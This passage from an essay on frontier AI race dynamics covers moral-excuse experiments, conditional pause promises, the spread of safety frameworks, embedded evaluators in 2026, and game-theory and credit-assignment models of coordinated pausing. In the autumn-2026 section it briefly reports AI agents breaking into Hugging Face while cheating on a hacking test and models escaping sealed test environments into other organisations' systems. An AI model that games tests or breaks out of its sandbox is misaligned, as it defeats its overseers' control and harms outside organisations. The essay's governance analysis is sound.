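Anthropic makes a weak offer of this sort in its appendix. Karnofsky describes it as a signal of intentions rather than a solution to the coordination problem, and thinks its benefits and downsides are both small. But he expects that if all the relevant companies took Anthropic's approach, such promises would do much to prevent them from competing to be the least careful.

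### Experiments with the excuse

Economists have studied whether people behave worse when they can tell themselves that someone else would do the same thing anyway. In *Morals and Markets* (2013), Armin Falk and Nora Szech offered participants money to let a mouse die. The mice were healthy but surplus to a laboratory's needs. About 46 per cent of participants who chose alone took €10 rather than save the mouse.

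Other participants traded instead. Each seller had a mouse and each buyer had €20. If a seller and a buyer agreed on a price, they kept the money and the mouse died. With one buyer and one seller, 72 per cent of sellers were willing to trade for €10 or less. With seven buyers and nine sellers in one market, 76 per cent were.

Most of the increase came before anyone could use the replacement excuse, though people often cite this result as evidence of the excuse's power. When there is only one buyer and one seller, either can save the mouse by refusing. The excuse becomes available in the larger market, where a buyer turned away by one seller can trade with another. The share rose by only about four more percentage points there. Bargaining, or sharing the guilt with a partner, seems to have mattered more.

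In *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2020), Falk, Szech and Thomas Neuber tested the excuse more directly. A participant is pivotal if their choice decides the outcome, given what the others do. Some participants decided alone whether one mouse would be killed, as before. Others decided simultaneously in groups of eight, and eight mice died if even one member agreed. Significantly more people agreed in the groups, and those who thought they were less likely to be pivotal were more likely to agree.

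Their reasoning was correct. If each of the other seven has an even chance of agreeing, the chance that none of them does is 1 in 128. Agreeing therefore adds an average of a sixteenth of a mouse to the number killed, compared with a whole mouse when someone decides alone. But if all eight have an even chance of agreeing, the mice survive only once in 256 times, so eight people can each be nearly right that their choice makes no difference and together make it almost certain that the mice die.

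The excuse doesn't always work, however. In *The Limits to Moral Erosion in Markets* (2017), Björn Bartling and Yagiz Özdemir compared people who could take a selfish action with people who knew that someone else could take it if they declined. Being replaceable made people more willing to take the action when no social norm condemned it, but made no difference when there was a clear norm that it was immoral.

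The result suggests why it matters what the industry regards as unacceptable, although a participant with €10 at stake is in a very different position from a chief executive with billions at stake and a board to answer to. Hardly anyone at a frontier developer would defend selling nerve agents by saying that another company would sell them anyway. But many people in the industry regard it as normal to train a more capable model before the safeguards are ready. If that came to seem shameful, fewer executives might find the excuse persuasive, even if their rivals were just as ready to do it in their place.

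These experiments show that people are more willing to do harm when they believe someone else would do it anyway. That belief is sometimes true, but the finding is relevant when a developer reports that it has examined its own situation and found that it is replaceable.

### What the argument licenses

Even if a developer is right about its rivals, the argument only justifies giving up restraint that would put it behind and whose benefits its rivals would largely cancel out. A rule that stops a model from helping with a coup barely slows a developer down, so a rival's recklessness is no reason to drop it. The same is true of publishing what the developer knows about its models' faults. Anthropic seems to accept something like this, since it keeps its existing safeguards and its duty to report risks regardless of what other developers do.

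For costly restraint, such as a long pause, the argument supports a conditional promise rather than none. If a company's only objection to stopping is that others won't, it should be willing to stop if they do. It should also be able to say beforehand which companies it means and what evidence about them it would accept. If it won't say, it can keep using its rivals as an excuse even after they stop.

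A developer that says it won't pause because its rivals would carry on should want a law that binds everyone, because the law would remove its reason for carrying on. Williams and Freund think that Anthropic, by its own logic, should push harder for regulation, though they recognise that the politics are difficult. If a developer cites its rivals when a campaigner asks it to pause, and then lobbies against a rule that would make those rivals pause too, it must have some other reason for carrying on.

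To justify abandoning restraint altogether, a company would have to show much more: that its rivals are worse, that they would cancel out nearly all of the effect of its restraint, and that no conditional offer or law could change what they do. METR originally advised a company in this position to exhaust its other options first, then tell its employees, its board and the government that what it is doing is no longer safe. Karnofsky would now tone down the language about immediate danger, because he expects a long period in which nobody can prove such danger exists. Williams and Freund doubt that a company's published report of unacceptable risk would alarm people as much as a pause would, if the company kept selling the model.

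## When one developer's choice moves the others

Rivals sometimes copy a developer's precaution. When they do, their response adds to the effect of its restraint (a negative offset), and a campaigner who persuaded that developer has also influenced its rivals. A developer that expects its rivals to cancel out its restraint usually assumes that its example won't make them more careful.

A change can spread from one developer to others in four ways. The simplest is imitation, in which rivals copy a practice because it wins them recruits, customers or praise. Legislators can also require every company to do something that one already does. Developers can each promise to do something if the other does. Finally, the same argument can persuade the leaders of several developers independently at about the same time.

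When several developers make the same change within a few weeks, it can be hard to tell from outside whether they imitated one another or each responded to the same argument. A campaigner should focus on the developer that rivals watch most closely if they tend to imitate it, but present the argument to all of them if they respond to the argument itself.

When someone persuades one developer to adopt a precaution, her effect on its rivals is only the change in what they do, whichever route the influence takes. Suppose each of four rivals has a 50 per cent chance of adopting the precaution anyway, and seeing the first developer adopt it raises that chance to 70 per cent. On average, 2.8 rivals then adopt it instead of two, so her total effect is the first developer's adoption plus an average of 0.8 additional rivals.

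### How safety frameworks spread

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes how he thinks imitation works. Many people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice it is known for, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top" and says that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

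This is one chief executive's recollection, and it supports his reasons for founding the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz likes the mechanism but sees a flaw. He writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that applicants who want to fit in at Anthropic may learn to mention the practice, leading other companies to overestimate how much recruits care.

Mowshowitz's larger objection is about speed. Amodei accepts that leading gives a company more influence but also accelerates the field. So if a developer stays ahead to get others to copy its precautions, they also match its pace. Mowshowitz thinks this is a bad trade-off if the precautions are inadequate, especially since Amodei grants that a company in second place has some influence too.

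The best-documented case is the spread of safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. A few days later, at a summit in Seoul hosted by the South Korean and British governments, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks by February 2025. Williams and Freund count 11 companies besides Anthropic that have adopted one, and say many modelled theirs on Anthropic's.

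Anthropic may have caused less of this than the order of events suggests. Karnofsky and METR were encouraging companies to adopt such policies before any company had one. If Anthropic had refused, they would have kept asking the others, and OpenAI might have gone first a few months later. The British government was also asking companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. Most of the 11 companies published their frameworks only after Seoul, many just before the deadline, as one would expect if they were responding to governments rather than copying a rival.

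Still, the governments had to know what to ask for. The Seoul text asked companies to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. It is easier to get sixteen companies to sign such a text when one of them has already published a similar policy. Without a record of the negotiations, my guess is that frameworks of some kind were coming anyway and that Anthropic's policy brought them forward and influenced their form.

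The spread into law is clearer. Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act, whose code of practice has a chapter on safety and security. Anthropic wanted this to happen. SiliconANGLE (2026) quoted Amodei in January as saying that the right place to start was legislation requiring every frontier company to follow the same transparency practices.

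A law applies even to companies that don't want to copy others, which removes the worry about falling behind them. But SB 53 mostly requires a large developer to publish a framework and follow it. The developer still chooses much of the framework's content, and can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons. So the law alone wouldn't have stopped Anthropic from dropping its implied promise to pause.

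The form of Anthropic's policy spread further than its strictest content, and it may also be the part that depended most on Anthropic. Somebody else would probably have thought of writing down danger thresholds. The arrangement in which each company writes its own thresholds and the law then holds it to them was less inevitable, since governments could have chosen licences instead.

The date a law passes matters less if the law lasts. Suppose that without Anthropic's example, California would have passed a similar law two years later, and that the law stays in force for twenty years. The law's contingency on that example is then 2/20, or 0.1.

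Companies can also copy a rival that weakens its commitments. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause, and Williams and Freund worried that other companies would use this as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the reports and published goals that Anthropic had introduced to compensate. A developer that strongly influences its rivals therefore does more harm than others when it weakens a commitment.

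### The promises of autumn 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test of hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had got out of sealed test environments and into other organisations' systems, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Over the following months, the leaders of several developers said the industry should slow down.

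In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps on 12 September. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The essay also linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, a letter from employees.

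Sam Altman replied that he agreed on the need to pace the frontier and that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Neither man had endorsed the whole plan, as Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted. Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. ETV Bharat reported that week that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and cited Meta's own delay of a model over safety concerns.

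Altman was already thinking about a slowdown before Amodei's essay, though his quick reply makes him seem to have been following Amodei. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported on 11 September, the day before the essay, that at a recent staff meeting Altman had discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rival developers. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

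Both leaders had seen the same incidents and heard similar warnings from staff, so they seem to have reached the general idea of slowing down for the same reasons. OpenAI's specific promise looks more like imitation, since Altman took up the one measure Amodei had just adopted and described the access in almost the same words. Without the essay, OpenAI might well have said something in favour of slowing down that month, but it probably wouldn't have made this promise.

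Anthropic had committed itself to evaluators whatever OpenAI did, so Altman's agreement didn't quite make the promise reciprocal. The two companies had managed a reciprocal exchange a year earlier, in the summer of 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models and both published the results, as OpenAI reported that August. That was easy to arrange because neither company had to slow down and each could see whether the other had done its part.

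### What the companies carried out

Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun giving METR employee-like access, on terms described in CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, but it can insist on narrow redactions, which METR may question in public.

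Other evaluators are less independent of Anthropic. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Accenture, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named, already ran a joint business group with the company, and a group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to commercial ties of this kind, according to Tom's Guide.

On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models could secretly work against their developers. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI declined to confirm it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was glad that OpenAI had done this and chosen credible partners,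 but thought it fell short of what Altman had promised.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, made the same complaint in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). As far as she could tell, only two of the four organisations could talk to employees, and none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations.

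OpenAI adopted a weaker form of Anthropic's practice within about two months, but Anthropic may not have caused the change. In late September, the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers had signed an accord at the White House that committed them to outside auditors. OpenAI cited the accord when it announced its assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and California sued the company over its safety record the same week. If the accord alone would have led OpenAI to sign the four agreements, Altman's September promise changed little. But the accord came after that promise, and both companies may have influenced the people who wrote it.

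The companies made less progress on slowing together. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it to improve the capabilities of later models. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, he wants a law that makes every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. Anthropic was also starting to train its next model at least six weeks late.

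Anthropic would accept a wait four to six times as long, 60 to 90 days instead of 14, if its rivals had to wait too. This gives a rough idea of how much competition matters to it. The typical lead is seven weeks, so a developer that waited 60 days alone could lose its lead, although the rule limits only one use of the model and the developer can keep working with older models.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found 14 days so inadequate that he was almost speechless. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that outsiders can't check the delay, because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date for training the next model. The company did mention a delay of more than a month in its October share filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The filing is decent evidence for investors, but a rival deciding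 whether to wait as well would want stronger evidence.

OpenAI published its own proposal a few hours after Amodei's, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). OpenAI wants shared limits on how far AI can exceed human abilities, partly so that cautious developers aren't at a disadvantage. The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* reports that OpenAI often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards, and that it paused work on its most capable models in September for that reason. OpenAI proposes to base the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, and to publish its own progress on that measure.

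By early December, two leading developers had each slowed something and called for a common rule, but they hadn't agreed on what it should be. Amodei had warned in September that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products. He expects evaluators to help with coordination. A developer that promises to wait if its rivals wait has to know whether they are waiting. METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, though with different access.

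### If all five have to stop

A partial precaution, or one that only half the companies adopt, is often worth something, but some results require every company to act. Suppose five developers could each build a system that nobody can control, and each will do so unless stopped. If only four are stopped, the fifth will still build one.

A campaigner persuades one of five developers to stop when it would otherwise have gone ahead. If each of the other four independently stops with probability q, the probability that all four stop is q^4. The expected benefit of persuading that one developer is therefore q^4 times the benefit of all five stopping.

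| Chance that each other developer stops (q) | Expected share of the prize (q^4) |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% |
| 0.7 | 24% |
| 0.8 | 41% |
| 0.9 | 66% |

Persuading the same developer to stop has about ten times as much impact when each of the others is very likely to stop as when each has an even chance of stopping. If the persuader's success also sets an example that raises q, each other developer's chance of stopping, from 0.5 to 0.7, the chance that all four others stop rises from 6 to 24 per cent. Three quarters of her impact then comes from the effect on the other four, even though the example raises each one's chance of stopping only modestly.

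Which developer a campaigner persuades matters a lot. If four developers each have a 90 per cent chance of stopping and the fifth has a 10 per cent chance, winning over the fifth raises the chance that all five stop by 59 percentage points. Making one of the willing developers certain to stop raises it by less than one point. Campaigners naturally talk most to leaders who already half agree with them, but in this case that would achieve almost nothing unless those leaders could persuade the reluctant one.

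The multiplication also assumes that each developer decides independently. Suppose instead that there is a 50 per cent chance of an incident so alarming that all four stop, and that otherwise none does. Each developer still has a 50 per cent chance of stopping, but the chance that they all stop is now 50 per cent rather than 6 per cent. The main attraction of a shared argument is that evidence that would convince every leader at once can be worth far more than the same amount of persuasion spread over separate decisions.

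The developer she persuades also has to consider what happens if the others carry on. Suppose the prize is worth 100 and a developer that stops without the others loses k. Stopping is worthwhile if q^4 × 100 is more than (1 − q^4) × k. When q is 0.5, k must be below about 7. When q is 0.9, k can be as high as about 191, almost twice the prize.

A conditional promise removes most of that disadvantage, because the developer doesn't stop until the others do. Anthropic earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did, and Tech Trenches dismissed this as a promise that "never has to be kept". That is roughly right for a pledge made by one developer, which at q = 0.5 would take effect only 6 per cent of the time. But if all five developers made the same pledge and could check on each other, it would take effect for all of them at once.

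### Prisoner's dilemmas and assurance games

Reassuring a developer that its rivals would stop works only if the developer would then stop too. In a prisoner's dilemma it would keep going, so a campaigner who proves that the rivals would stop only shows the developer that it could safely overtake them.

In an assurance game, each developer prefers to stop if the others stop and to race if they don't. The previous section's two-developer example with a threshold of 57 per cent was an assurance game. If five developers have the same payoffs and all must stop, the chance that the other four all stop has to exceed 57 per cent, so each of the four must be at least 87 per cent likely to stop. Developers that want to stop may therefore keep racing even when each is fairly confident that the others will stop, and adding more developers makes this problem worse.

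In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) modelled when a mutual pause would be stable between two states, rather than companies, developing superintelligence. Racing improves a state's chance of winning, but if it wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control of the AI, a risk that a pausing state does not take. Winning safely is worth 1, losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, and loss of control by either state is worth −C to both. W is the winner's advantage, and at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.

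The table applies the paper's formulas to three settings, assuming the two states are equally capable. The second column is the chance that a racing state beats one that pauses, which falls as the technology becomes more uncertain.

| Winner's advantage (W) | Chance that racing beats pausing | Both race if C is below | Either outcome is stable if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
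| 1 | 82% | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 68% | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 82% | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, if losing control is less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good, each state races whatever the other does. Both would be better off if both paused, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. Between 1.6 and 8.9, they play an assurance game, which Roussel and colleagues call the world of Trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses even if the other races.

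A mutual pause becomes easier to sustain when winning matters less or when racing is less likely to succeed. Fear of losing control helps as well, and it only has to be fear, because states act on the cost they perceive. Roussel and colleagues argue that this perceived cost is rising, and point to open letters, opinion polls and new government institutes. Those show that more people take the danger seriously. They don't show that any government thinks it is 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. (Two of the paper's authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence.)

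When one state is more capable than the other, the less capable one is the obstacle to a mutual pause. Suppose W is 1 and the leading state would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice. The leader is then willing to join a mutual pause however small C is. The other state has little hope of winning unless it races while the leader pauses, so it joins only if C is above about 3.6. The companies that Karnofsky describes as just behind the frontier may be in a similar position, since they would see a leader's pause as an opportunity.

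The comparison with companies is imperfect. A government can force two companies to keep an agreement, but nobody can do that to two superpowers. However, there are more than two frontier developers, and Roussel and colleagues expect extra players to shrink the range of conditions in which pausing is rational. In their model, a state can also pause and still win, so a "pause" is closer to slow, careful development than to stopping. Each state chooses only once, so neither can take a small first step, such as letting in evaluators, and see whether the other follows.

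### Who gets the credit

Joint results are also a problem for the definition of counterfactual impact. Suppose three developers sign an agreement worth 100 that would have collapsed if any one of them had pulled out. Each developer's impact is 100, so their impacts add up to 300, three times what the agreement achieved. The first section's case of two companies with a dangerous model had the opposite problem, since their impacts added up to zero.

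Nuño Sempere argued in a 2019 post on the EA Forum that effective altruists should instead use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing the gains from cooperation. A developer's Shapley value is the value it adds by signing, averaged over every order in which the three developers could sign. In each order, the first two add nothing and the last adds 100. Each developer signs last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets a third of the total. For the two companies with the dangerous model, whichever comes first adds all the harm. Each comes first in one of the two possible orders, so each is responsible for half the harm.

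Shapley values always add up to the total, which makes them useful for sharing credit, blame or costs, but they can mislead someone deciding what to do. The philosopher Derek Parfit showed why in "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics", a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In his example, a hundred miners are trapped, and four people are needed on a platform to raise the lift. You could be the fourth, or you could go elsewhere and save ten other people by yourself. If you go, a fifth person will take your place.

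If you join the rescue, your equal share is 25 lives, which looks better than saving ten people elsewhere. But a fifth person would take your place if you didn't join, so the miners survive either way, and the ten others die if you join. In Parfit's next case, there is no fifth person, and you could save fifty people elsewhere. Your share of 25 is less than fifty, but if you leave, a hundred people die. In both cases, the right answer comes from comparing what happens if you join with what happens if you don't.

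Counterfactual reasoning can also mislead when everyone uses it separately. Suppose that each of the three developers could skip the agreement and do safety research worth 60. If each is sure that the other two will sign, signing adds 100 and research adds only 60, so all three sign and achieve 100. Together they could have achieved 180 by doing research instead. Each developer's Shapley value from the agreement is 33, which is less than 60 and so correctly suggests that three separate projects would be worth more. But this helps only if the developers can change plans together. If one left while the others still signed, the agreement's value of 100 would be lost in exchange for research worth 60.

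Parfit thought people should also consider the combined effects of what they do. He thought an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the act by itself changes nothing. That applies to the two companies with the dangerous model, and to five developers who each race because the other four will.

The evaluators at OpenAI are a milder example. If Altman's promise and the White House accord would each have been enough to bring them in, removing either one alone would have changed nothing, even though each has a Shapley value of half. A historian of that autumn should give both some credit, but someone deciding in August whether to ask Anthropic for a public commitment needed to estimate how likely other pressure was to produce the same result.

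If five developers must all stop, a campaigner trying to persuade one of them should decide whether to try using q^4, the chance that the other four stop, adjusted for any example her developer might set. If all five stop, and each needed its own campaigner to persuade it, then five developers and five campaigners were all necessary, and her share of the credit is a tenth. Each campaigner could truthfully tell her donors that the pause wouldn't have happened without her. A donor who funded all five and added up those claims would count the same pause five times.
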